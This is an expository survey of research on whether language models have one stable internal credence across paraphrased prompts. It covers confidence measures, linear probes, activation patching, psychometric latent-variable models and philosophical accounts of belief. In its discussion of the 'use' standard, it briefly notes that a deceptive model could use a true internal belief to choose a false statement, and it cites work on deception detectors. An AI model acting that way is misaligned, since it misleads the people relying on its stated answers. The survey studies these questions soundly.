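# Testing for a shared internal representation behind a language model's confidence across paraphrases

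## Why one question gets several confidences, and how to look inside a model

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. When the model answers a factual question, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right can help a system decide whether to abstain or pass a hard question to a stronger model. Researchers call this estimate the model's confidence. They can ask the model to state it, compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, or ask the question many times and count how often the same answer comes back. But the estimate depends on the prompt, including parts that have no bearing on whether the answer is right.

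Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, give an extreme case. They asked a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters which element, with an atomic weight of 22 and a name from Greek mythology, has the symbol Ti. They put the question ten times and reworded only the instruction in front of it, from "answer the question" to "provide an answer for the question", with small differences in how they asked for brevity. The model's answer had the same meaning every time. They then asked how confident the model was in it. Under five of the instructions it stated 1.00, and under the other five it stated 0.00. (The question contains a slip, since 22 is titanium's atomic number and not its weight. That might justify some hesitation, but the slip was there in all ten prompts.)

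Perhaps the model has one degree of belief that the answer is titanium, and the instructions distort how the model reports it. Perhaps it has several, and each prompt elicits a different one. Or perhaps it has none, and the number it gives is only a plausible continuation of the text. In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Realism about a single credence is the view that one internal state, with one value per proposition, underlies the confidence a model shows under different prompts. Instrumentalism about credence is the weaker view that attributing a credence to a model is legitimate if it predicts the model's behaviour, whatever the internals are like. Smolin and Wilder (2026) take a broadly instrumentalist approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, where they fit one hidden number to a model's responses under 16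 prompts.

The titanium case is far from typical. Across four datasets, the standard deviation of stated confidence over the ten instructions averaged about .014, compared with .5 for titanium. But steady confidence is weak evidence of a stable belief. A model that states .95 for everything is perfectly steady, and in the same experiments stated confidence also hardly changed when the meaning of the answer did.

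### Four ways to measure confidence

Verbalized confidence is the number or label that the model states in its answer. Token confidence comes from the probabilities behind the text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so a researcher can feed it a finished answer and record the probability of each token in turn. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the usual length-normalized form is the geometric mean:

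token confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities .9 and .4, their product is .36, and the token confidence is the square root of that, .6. Without the root, long answers would score low just for being long. Each probability depends on all the text before the token, including the prompt, so rewording the question can change the confidence even when the answer stays the same.

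A measure known as P(True) also uses token probabilities, but reads them from a verdict. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and compares the probabilities of the two replies:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

Measuring agreement among samples requires no access to the model's probabilities. The researcher samples k answers with some randomness and computes the share that match the rated answer in meaning. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use k = 16 in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They state that treating this share as a credence assumes the model produces each answer with a frequency equal to its credence in that answer. This isn't guaranteed, because the randomness in sampling comes from the decoding procedure, while a credence concerns uncertainty about the world.

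All four are kinds of expressed confidence, meaning confidence that a researcher obtains from the model's outputs. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists the same four families and adds a fifth, the trained probe, which uses the model's internal state.

### Question, format and answer

Reports that a model's confidence "changes with the prompt" run together at least three different changes.

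One reason a model gives different confidences for the same question is a change in wording. Mahaut and colleagues give the pair "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the name of the French capital city?". Both ask for the same fact, so a model with a single credence should be equally confident in its answer to each. Matta and colleagues phrased each of 1,500 facts in two ways and found that agreement among samples shifted by .163 on average between phrasings. Some of that shift is noise. With 16 samples per wording, two batches drawn under identical wording would differ by about .14 on a question where the true agreement rate is one half, and by less at other rates. Stated confidence changed much less in the same test, but mainly because it was close to certainty for nearly every question.

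The same question can also be posed in different elicitation formats. Researchers may ask the model for a probability between 0 and 1, a percentage, or a choice among labels, such as the ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain" in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They may also offer it a bet. Smolin and Wilder raise the case of a model that gives an event a 60% probability and then refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds, which that probability would make attractive. Confidence can differ widely between formats. On a hard multiple-choice test, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token confidence for the same items.

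The wording of the request affects the confidence a model reports, even within one format. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) held 99 questions and their answers fixed for two commercial models and asked for confidence again with two equivalent prompts. One paraphrased the original request, and the other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from one. Scores moved by .043 to .084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of .8. These shifts are more representative than the titanium case, though the sample is small.

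Finally, the wording of the rated answer can vary. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave models two correct forms of the same answer to questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset that lists several accepted spellings. Models stated .114 more confidence in the dataset's standard form than in the first alternative on its list. This gap was larger than the .074 gap between the standard form and a plausible wrong answer. When the alternative spelling replaced the standard form, the wrong answer received slightly more confidence than the correct one. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) also found, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, that chat models express more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

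If two questions mean the same thing, or two strings give the same answer, a realist has to treat any difference in confidence as distortion. But a difference between formats need not be distortion, because a label, a bet and a probability can express the same credence on different scales.

### One answer, several contexts

Kim and Kang's main experiment used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, which makes 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 items each. Every model answered each question under a prompt that asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the question, the answer, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured the answer's token probabilities. That text ranged from the question followed by "Answer:", which was the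 bare context, to the full prompt that had produced the answer.

Mean token confidence was .149 in the bare context and .732 under the original prompt. That difference alone is compatible with realism about the model's credences. A prompt might stretch or shift the scale on which a credence appears, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius give different numbers for the same temperature.

Checking this requires a measure that ignores scale, such as AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged. In Kim and Kang's data, the AUROC of token confidence rose in all 20 settings, from an average of .568 in the bare context to .757 under the original prompt. So the context changed the order of the answers as well as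 the scale. Stated confidence, which stayed fixed throughout, had an AUROC of .702. It ranked answers better than token confidence in the bare context but worse under the original prompt, so a comparison of the two methods could favor either one depending on the context.

Kim and Kang then built up the original prompt piece by piece. The model's reply opens with "Guess:" in every row below except the bare context.

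| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bare context | .149 | .568 |
| Question alone | .229 | .611 |
| Question with an instruction to give only a short guess | .582 | .719 |
| Original prompt without the request for a probability | .663 | .759 |
| Full original prompt | .732 | .757 |

Telling the model to answer briefly makes the largest difference. Asking for a probability raises the scores but doesn't improve the ranking. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so the single word "titanium" gets a low probability however sure the model is of the element. That explanation is conjecture, but it fits a warning in Mahaut and colleagues' survey that sequence probabilities reflect how a claim is made more than the claim itself. If it is right, the result is only weak evidence against realism in general, because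 token confidence after a bare question mixes belief with a preference about phrasing. The result still rules out the simplest version of realism, in which each prompt only applies its own order-preserving scale to the same credence.

The original prompt may have an advantage in this comparison, since the models chose their answers under it. Kim and Kang repeated the measurement with answers that the models had produced under the short-guess instruction. AUROC was then .573 in the bare context, .730 under the confidence prompt and .775 under the prompt that had produced the answers. The prompt that produced the answers does have an advantage, but most of the gap from the bare context remains without it. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models of up to 72 billion parameters. In base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings.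 Many of those models' replies ignored the requested format and were excluded, so it is hard to say whether instruction training produces the effect. The experiment varies the conditions of measurement but never rewords a question, so it does not test sensitivity to paraphrase.

### Activations and probes

Testing a claim about a model's internal state requires examining the stages of computation before the output. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers, usually thousands of them, called an activation. A 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 1,600 activations, so the researcher has to choose which ones to examine.

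A probe's result can depend on which token it reads. Xia and colleagues asked a Llama model which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. A probe on the final token of the answer gave .07 to "Concave lens" and 1.00 to "Concave", though both are correct. Another probe, on the final token of the question, gave .90 to both, but also to the wrong answer "Convex", because the model had not yet produced an answer at that point.

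A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a quantity from activations. The linear kind has the form

probed confidence = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets w and b so that the output matches known labels. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space. Moving h along w raises the probed confidence, and moving it at right angles to w leaves the value unchanged.

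A probe trained on correctness labels estimates the chance that the answer is right, while one trained on the model's stated confidence predicts that stated confidence. In the second case, researchers often drop σ and fit w · h + b directly. The weight vectors of the two probes can point in different directions even at the same layer and position.

For yes-or-no labels AUROC serves to score a probe. For a graded quantity, the standard measure is explained variance:

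R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the mean of the true values. Perfect prediction gives an R² of 1, predicting the mean every time gives 0, and a probe that does worse than the mean on new data gets a negative value. Unlike AUROC, R² is sensitive to scale. If a new wording raises every probe output by 0.3, the ranking stays the same, and so does AUROC, but R² can fall sharply.

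### Reading a quantity and using it

If a probe predicts correctness well, the activations contain information about correctness that the probe can extract, but the model may not use that information when it states a confidence. For example, questions about famous people are easier than questions about obscure ones, and activations will reflect how familiar a name is. A probe could therefore score well by detecting familiarity, while the model's stated confidence depends on something else. Some of the information may also be available from the prompt's wording alone, so researchers compare the probe with a surface baseline, a predictor that uses only the words of the prompt. A probe that beats this baseline has found information beyond the wording, but later layers may still not use what an earlier layer contains.

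*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) shows that a probe can track something other than what it was trained to predict. Tran trained a linear probe on a model's first answers to predict whether they were correct, froze it, and tracked its output as a simulated user replied. On Qwen2.5-7B, the output rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but it also rose when the model repeated a mistake, on 79 of the 80 questions in that group. Across turns, the output followed whether the model had settled on an answer, not whether the answer was correct. The pattern held on new questions for this model and had some support in Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold in four other models. Tran describes the evidence as correlational and calls the probe's output a "persistence readout" without claiming that it causes the answer.

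To test whether the model uses a direction, a researcher has to change the activation and measure the effect. Steering does this by adding a multiple of a chosen vector v to the activation h during a run, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. If v encodes the confidence that the model uses, stated confidence should rise with positive α and fall with negative α, while the answer stays the same. Strong steering can produce activations that no ordinary text would, so an effect at high strength is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

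Activation patching avoids that problem by using values the model has actually computed. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, say a question that yields high confidence and one that yields low confidence, and copies the activation at one layer and position from one run into the other. If the model's confidence moves toward that of the source run, the copied activation contains something that affects expressed confidence. That something may still be the topic or the answer, since the patch can copy those too. To avoid this, the researcher can match the two prompts closely or patch only the component of the activation along w.

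## What the claim of a single credence predicts

No probe or patch can count for or against a single credence until the claim has a form that an experiment could contradict. A causal model gives it one:

c_ij = f_j(z_i) + noise

Here i stands for a question-answer pair, and z_i is the model's credence that the answer is right. The index j stands for a prompt, and c_ij is the confidence that a researcher obtains for pair i under prompt j. The response function f_j describes how prompt j turns a credence into a report. One prompt might push every report toward 1, and another might restrict reports to ten labels. The realist claim is that the credence does not depend on the prompt, which is why z has no index j. A new prompt can therefore change the report only through f_j and the noise.

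Written this loosely, the model would fit any data. Smolin and Wilder, who fit a model of this kind to outputs, note that one real number can encode arbitrary behaviour if the response functions are flexible enough. For example, if a language model reports .7, .2 and .9 under three prompts, we can set z to .729 and let each response function pick out one decimal digit and divide it by ten. The fit is perfect, but z is meaningless. To rule this out, a realist has to require each f_j to be increasing, so that a higher credence never produces a lower report, and to be the same function for every question.

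The noise under one prompt should also be statistically independent of the noise under another. Psychometrics, the theory of psychological testing, makes the same assumption in models of this form, which it has used for a century with people in place of questions and test items in place of prompts. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) states the basic idea that if one hidden variable underlies a set of answers, then the answers are statistically independent among people who have the same value of that variable.

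The central prediction follows directly. If z₁ is greater than z₂, then f_j(z₁) is at least as great as f_j(z₂) for every j, so all prompts should put the questions in the same order, apart from noise. How much disorder noise can excuse depends on how reliable each prompt is. When the response functions are roughly linear, the correlation between prompts A and B across questions should be

r_AB = √(r_AA × r_BB)

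where r_AA is the correlation between two separate measurements under prompt A. Two prompts that each correlate .8 with themselves should therefore correlate .8 with each other. If they correlate only .4, something other than one credence and independent noise is at work.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a simpler test of this kind. It used three formats for stated confidence and assumed that a stable latent property should produce a correlation of at least .60 between formats. Two of the formats correlated at only .126, and the paper rejects the hypothesis. How much this counts against realism depends on how consistent each format is with itself. If a model states 95 for nearly every question, the remaining variation may be mostly noise, which would make the correlation low even if the underlying credence were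 perfectly stable.

A realist can also wrongly dismiss departures from f_j(z_i) as noise. Token confidence involves no sampling, so the same prompt and answer give essentially the same number each time. Any departure must come from an interaction between that question and that prompt. A few such interactions can be treated as distortion, but if they are as large as the differences between questions, the single value no longer explains much.

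### Four rival explanations

A model might have a credence whenever it answers, but a different one under each prompt. The equation then becomes c_ij = f_j(z_ij) + noise. Philosophers have a version of this view for people, called fragmentation, in which different contexts can elicit different beliefs from the same person. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) considers a bolder version for language models, in which each session produces a separate agent. In their example, a model writes poetry one day and plays chess the next, and the chess player has no interest in poetry. Such a division is more natural between poetry and chess than between two phrasings of a question about the capital of France. The model's credence could still change between the phrasings, but the change would be unjustified because neither phrasing contains evidence that the other lacks.

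A belief may also be less precise than a single number. In the theory of imprecise probability, a believer has a set of probability distributions, so a proposition gets a range of probabilities, such as .4 to .9. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) applies this theory by adding several small trained modules to one frozen model. Together, the modules give each candidate answer a lower and an upper probability, and the system commits to an answer only if no distribution in the set favours another. Engineers can therefore build a system with imprecise credences, but this is not evidence that an ordinary model has them.

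If the model holds a range of credence for each question, prompts could reverse the order of two questions without any change inside the model. Suppose one question has a range from .4 to .9 and another has a range from .6 to .7. A prompt that elicits the upper end of each range gives .9 and .7, and a prompt that elicits the lower end gives .4 and .6. Questions whose ranges do not overlap should stay in the same order under every prompt, whereas their order could change if the model had a separate value for each prompt.

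Even a sharp credence may be only part of the internal state. Someone who has seen 5 heads in 10 tosses and someone who has seen 500 in 1,000 both expect heads half the time. After sixteen more heads, the proportion of heads rises to .81 for the first person and .51 for the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tests for this difference in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The researchers induced beliefs in several ways, such as by listing outcomes, summarizing them, stating a rate or steering activations. They then added the same sixteen observations and measured how far the prediction moved. A realist can accept that beliefs differ in weight, meaning how much evidence it takes to move them, and treat weight as a second property of the state rather than a second credence, but a probe that reads only one number would miss it.

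Alternatively, the language model may have no credence, and z may be only a useful summary of its behaviour. Borsboom and colleagues explain the difference with socioeconomic status, which researchers compute from income, education and neighbourhood. A raise changes a person's status, but status doesn't cause the raise. They call a measurement model formative when the measured variables determine the summary variable in this way. In a reflective model, the underlying variable causes the measurements, as when a dominant personality leads someone to answer yes to several questions about power. Realism about credence needs a reflective model. On the formative reading, a researcher can average a language model's reports and call the result its confidence, but nothing inside the language model corresponds to the average. The formative reading fits a remark in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities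 as Model Predictions* (2026) that one can assign implicit degrees of belief to any agent that acts consistently.

The hardest alternative to rule out is that the reports share a cause other than a belief. Suppose the model has an internal state that tracks how difficult or familiar a question is, and uses it to report confidence under every prompt. Then c_ij = f_j(d_i) + noise, where d_i is difficulty instead of credence, and the reports are as orderly as they would be if they came from a single credence.

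Models' activations contain information about how hard people find a problem. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), linear probes predicted human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics problems with a correlation of up to .88. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes used activations from before the model began its answer. They predicted how hard a problem is for people with correlations of .83 to .87, but from the same activations they predicted how often the model would solve it with correlations of only .40 to .64. Both predictions beat baselines that used only the problem's words or length. So a probe could easily find a state that is stable, present before the answer and related to success, but that mostly reflects what people find hard.

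We can distinguish credence from difficulty by keeping the question the same and changing the proposed answer. The question "Which element has the symbol Ti?" is equally hard whether the proposed answer is titanium or tin, but a credence should be high for one answer and low for the other.

### A shared direction without a shared value

If a model has a single credence for each question, two wordings should share a direction in activation space along which confidence varies, and each question should have the same position along that direction under both. A probe trained under one wording may work under the other because they share only the direction, so its success doesn't show that the model has the same confidence under both.

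Suppose a probe reads four answers, two correct and two wrong, under wordings A and B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probed confidence, wording A | Probed confidence, wording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | .9 | .7 |
| 2 | yes | .7 | .9 |
| 3 | no | .4 | .2 |
| 4 | no | .2 | .4 |

AUROC compares each correct answer with each wrong one, which makes four pairs. The correct answer scores higher in all four under both wording A and wording B, so the AUROC is 1 for each wording. A researcher who looked only at this number would conclude that the probe transfers perfectly.

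The order of the answers has changed, however. From highest to lowest it is 1, 2, 3, 4 under wording A and 2, 1, 4, 3 under wording B, so each answer has moved by one rank. For n answers with rank differences d, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (4 × 15) = 0.6

No increasing function can rescale the values under A into those under B, because it would have to send .9 to .7 and .7 to .9. AUROC doesn't change because it only compares correct answers with wrong ones. With only four answers, noise could produce the same pattern, but if repeated runs gave the same eight numbers, a single credence could not account for them. A separate value for each prompt could account for them. So could a range from .7 to .9 for both correct answers and from .2 to .4 for both wrong ones, if the wording haphazardly affected where in the range each value fell.

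A shared value doesn't imply a shared direction either. A model could hold a credence of .7 in an answer under both wordings but store it along a different direction for each. A probe trained on one wording would then fail on the other, but two probes, one trained on each wording, would agree on every question.

Psychometricians face a related problem when they give a test to two groups, for instance in two languages. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) lists three steps they use to check that the test measures the same thing in both. In both groups, the items should form the same factors, relate to those factors with the same strength, and have the same baselines. For a probe, the last two steps roughly require the same weights w and constant b under every wording. A test can pass all three steps even when the two groups differ greatly in the trait. Similarly, a probe can work identically under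 two wordings and correctly measure a difference in the model's confidence between them.

### Four standards for a belief representation

A researcher can pay people to report their credences honestly. Under the Brier rule, for example, a person who announces a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If their real credence is p, the expected payment changes with x at the rate 2(p − x), so it is highest when x equals p. But a language model can't receive the money, and it might not care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, conclude that researchers should look for beliefs inside the model, which they can access far better than a human brain. They propose four standards for what counts as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy,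 coherence, uniformity and use.

**Accuracy** applies to subjects on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that beliefs should help explain why the model performs well, and a representation that is mostly wrong about well-known facts explains little. For graded confidence, they require a good score under a rule like Brier's, which penalizes both confident errors and needless doubt. Accuracy can't identify a belief by itself, because on any usable dataset other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein cite their earlier tests of probes that had classified common facts with more than 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Accuracy is the standard least connected to a single credence, since a model could have a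 single stable credence in each proposition and still be badly wrong.

**Coherence** means logical consistency for plain beliefs and the probability axioms for credences. If a probe reads .8 for a statement and .6 for its negation, the readings are incoherent because they add up to 1.4 instead of 1. The same probe should also work on combinations of statements, and a conjunction should never get a higher value than either of its parts. Herrmann and Levinstein extend the standard to rephrasing, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same value. They argue for coherence because theories of rational belief assume it, and because a measurement method that reacts to superficial changes in a sentence is unreliable. They add that without coherence an interpreter couldn't say how the model takes the world to be. But coherence alone doesn't show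 that a probe reads the model's own beliefs, because a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe, for example, could be about as coherent.

**Uniformity** requires a model to use the same representation, read in the same way, across subjects. A reading of .8 should mean the same for the location of a city as for the size of a number. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this standard as pragmatic. If the representation is uniform, a researcher can train a probe where the answers are known and use it where they aren't. If we extend the requirement from subjects to wordings, paraphrases must share a direction. Herrmann and Levinstein also report weak evidence against uniformity. In work by Marks and Tegmark, positive and negative statements about cities seemed to have different truth directions. Realism about a model's beliefs could still be true if uniformity failed, since a model might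 track truth piecemeal. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but without a single representation of them.

**Use** requires that the representation help determine the model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein base this requirement on standard accounts of belief, in which beliefs guide action. Steering and patching can test it, but a test for credences has to measure degrees of confidence, because an intervention that only flips the model's verdict from true to false may have acted on an all-or-nothing belief. A small shift in a credence should produce a small shift in stated confidence, and perhaps in the odds at which the model accepts a bet. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that use is hard to establish in general, because a model's behavior depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. For example, a deceptive model may use a true belief to choose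 a false statement, where an honest model would state the belief.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a state could meet these standards without being a belief. It might be an acceptance, something a person acts on without necessarily believing it. For example, a lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent. Like beliefs, acceptances guide behaviour and have to be fairly coherent, but they vary with what is at stake, while beliefs should respond only to evidence. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to detect this difference or to recognize fragmented beliefs, and that researchers need to observe behaviour across many contexts.

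The objection is strong against a probe trained and tested under one prompt but weaker against one tested on the same question under many prompts, because that test measures variation across contexts. To separate belief from acceptance, though, the prompts would also have to vary how serious a mistake would be while keeping the evidence the same.

### Whether current methods track credences

All this assumes that talk of a model's credences is literal. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) defend three claims about such talk, concerning what it means, whether models have credences, and the methods for measuring them.

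They argue that scientists who attribute credences to a model generally mean it literally. Scientists attribute confidence in propositions about the world and not only in which token comes next, so the attributions can't be shorthand for token probabilities. The attributions also aren't just a way to describe useful numbers, because many researchers want models to be honest about their confidence and recognize that a model could give well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person.

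Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. Credences might be the best explanation of some abilities, such as finding a way through a space described only in text, but statistical patterns in language might explain these too. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but this shows only that the activations contain that information. Such a probe would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even if the model has a belief-like state, that state need not come in degrees, as credences do.

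Their third claim is that current methods may fail to track credences even if models have them. A single stated number is one draw from a random process, so whether it matches the credence is partly luck. Averaging over many draws removes the luck, but the result then depends on the sampler's settings. A low temperature, for instance, makes the most likely tokens even more likely, so the model looks more consistent. Keeling and Street suggest settings that leave the model's own probabilities unchanged, but they say we still lack a positive reason to expect the frequencies of answers to reflect credences.

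Keeling and Street try several rules for deriving a credence from token probabilities. A credence can't be the probability of "Yes" alone, because "sure" and "absolutely" are also affirmative answers. Adding up the probabilities of all affirmative tokens doesn't work either, because some probability goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle". Dividing that sum by the total for affirmations and denials, as P(True) does in a simple form, removes the irrelevant words but also discards "probably" and "unsure", which express real attitudes. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one credence. They also object that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can yield different probabilities, so any rule based on one of these questions favors it arbitrarily.

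The objection from rewording defeats any rule that equates a credence with one output, but not the causal model, which treats every output as a more or less distorted reading of the credence. If every reading may be distorted, though, we can't tell from the readings alone which is closest to the actual credence.

### Why a realist needs internal evidence

Matta and colleagues point out that when a measure based on repeated sampling violates the rules of probability, either the model's credences are incoherent or the samples express them badly. Similarly, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that it is easy to catch a language model contradicting itself, but that if the model only produces text, it isn't obvious what evidence we should use to decide which statement is its real belief.

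Even if the outputs are orderly and the causal model fits them well, the fit alone doesn't determine the scale of z. Replacing every z with its square and adjusting each response function to undo the change leaves the predictions exactly the same. Additional constraints can narrow down the scale, such as requiring credences in competing answers to add up to 1.

A good fit also doesn't show that z exists. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins and a researcher scored the tosses as test answers. The data fit a standard single-trait model perfectly, although no trait had produced them. Borsboom and colleagues also cite a proof that a model with n continuous traits implies the same averages and correlations as a model with n + 1 types of person, so one continuous trait looks the same as two types. Correlations between prompts therefore can't distinguish a language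 model's graded credence from a division into questions the model knows and questions it doesn't.

In psychometrics, differences in intelligence might account for differences in scores between people, even if "intelligence" names nothing that operates within any one person. Philosophers of psychology dispute whether such a variable can be a cause. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, discusses Weinberger's argument that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within the individual. Realism about credence makes the stronger claim that a state inside the model produces the report on each occasion. Psychologists can't set a person's intelligence to a new value and repeat the test, but a researcher with an open-weight model can change a candidate state in a single run, keep everything else the same and see whether the reported confidence changes.

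An interpretationist doesn't need to fill any of these gaps. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On the version relevant here, a model's credences are the degrees of belief that best predict its actions, assuming it is rational. Two models could give identical outputs to every possible prompt even if one computes a single value and uses it in every response, while the other has a separate mechanism for each prompt. An interpretationist has to attribute the same credences to both, whereas a realist would say that only the first has a single credence. No experiment on outputs could settle this disagreement.

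Goldstein and Levinstein contrast interpretationism with representationalism, which requires an internal state that represents the proposition and plays the right causal role. They think instability under changes of prompt may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. It affects both theories, because interpretationism requires behaviour orderly enough to explain and representationalism requires representations that guide behaviour stably. But they think the question is easier to settle for representationalism, because researchers can inspect everything inside the model. Realism about a single credence is a demanding form of representationalism, because it adds that the state has one value per proposition whatever the prompt.

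Interpretationists can fairly reply that internal evidence means little without behaviour. A probe needs labels, and a direction counts as confidence only because of how it relates to answers, bets and reports. But Borsboom and colleagues object that instrumentalism can't explain why a predictive model works. If one number predicts a language model's responses to many prompts, a realist can offer an explanation, and internal tests can check it.

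### What each view predicts

Four internal tests can help decide between realism and its rivals. They check whether one probe direction works across wordings, whether a question keeps the same internal value when reworded, whether one state causes the model's confidence under every prompt, and whether probed confidence agrees with expressed confidence.

Steering alone may not be enough for the causal test. If the model stores a different value under each prompt but always in the same place, steering there will change the confidence under every prompt, just as realism predicts. Activation patching between two runs of the same question under different prompts is more informative. If the state holds a single credence, the copied state is the same as the original and the reported confidence should not change, but if each prompt has its own value, it should. A null result is informative only if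 copying the state from a different question does change the reported confidence, since otherwise the state may play no role in producing it.

A common cause such as question difficulty could pass all four tests if the questions vary and each has only one proposed answer. The last row of the table therefore includes a control that keeps the question the same and changes the proposed answer. All entries allow for noise.

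| View | One direction works across wordings | A question keeps its internal value | One state causes the confidence under every prompt | Probed and expressed confidence agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism about a single credence | Likely, but the model could store one value along several directions | Yes | Yes, and a swap between prompts changes nothing | Yes, after an increasing rescaling for each prompt |
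| A separate value for each prompt | Possible | No, and the order of questions can change | No, and a swap between prompts moves the report | Yes within a prompt, less well across prompts |
| A stable range of values | Likely for each end of the range | Both ends stay fixed, but a single reading can move between them | Yes, but the state needs at least two numbers | Reports stay within the range, but overlapping questions can change order |
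| No credence, only a useful summary | No reason to expect it | No reason to expect it | No, and effects differ between prompts | Only where both happen to track the same thing |
| A common cause that is not belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes across questions, but not when only the proposed answer changes |

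## Evidence from outputs: fitting one hidden number to many prompts

Researchers can test part of the causal model of realism from a language model's outputs alone. If one credence underlies the language model's answers, someone who has seen some of the answers should be able to infer the credence and predict the rest. Smolin and Wilder ran this test on nine language models.

### Sixteen prompts about one event

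The cases come from three domains, with 500 in each. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to find the werewolves among them, and judges whether a named player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and judges whether one condition has a higher average outcome than the other.

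For each case, sixteen prompts ask about the same event. Three ask how likely it is, as a number from 0 to 1, a label from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a choice among five ranges of probability. The other thirteen ask for a decision between two options. One of these is a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve cover four decision problems, each in three forms. In one problem, the first form tells the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%. The second states that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The third offers a bet that gains four points if the patient is sick and loses one point otherwise. To maximize expected value, the model should choose to screen or take the bet when the probability is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The other problems have thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

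All sixteen prompts ask the model to reason before it answers. They vary the elicitation format and the decision, but they describe the case in the same words, so the experiment doesn't test paraphrases of the case.

Smolin and Wilder then give each case one number z, which stands for the model's credence that the event is true. For a yes-or-no decision, the response function is

log-odds(yes) = α_j + β_j × log-odds(z), with β_j > 0

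where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The constants α_j and β_j belong to prompt j and are the same for every case. With β_j = 2 and α_j = 2.77, for example, the model says yes half the time when z is .2. It says yes 16% of the time when z is .1 and 88% of the time when z is .4. For the prompt that asks for a number, the function scatters the reports around z itself. This fixes the scale, which outputs would otherwise leave open: a z of .3 means that the model states .3 on average.

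Smolin and Wilder use about 80% of the cases to fit the response functions and decide when to stop fitting, which leaves about 100 test cases per domain. For each test case, they infer z from the three likelihood reports and use it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then infer z from the decisions and use it to predict the reports.

### Why the response functions have to increase

If the response functions are unrestricted, one number can store every answer in its digits. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) gives an extreme example, a smooth formula with one adjustable parameter. With the right value, the formula reproduces a drawing of an animal or a recording of a voice saying "Hello world". Storing fifty numbers at modest precision requires a parameter with about 120 decimal digits, and the formula still can't predict the fifty-first.

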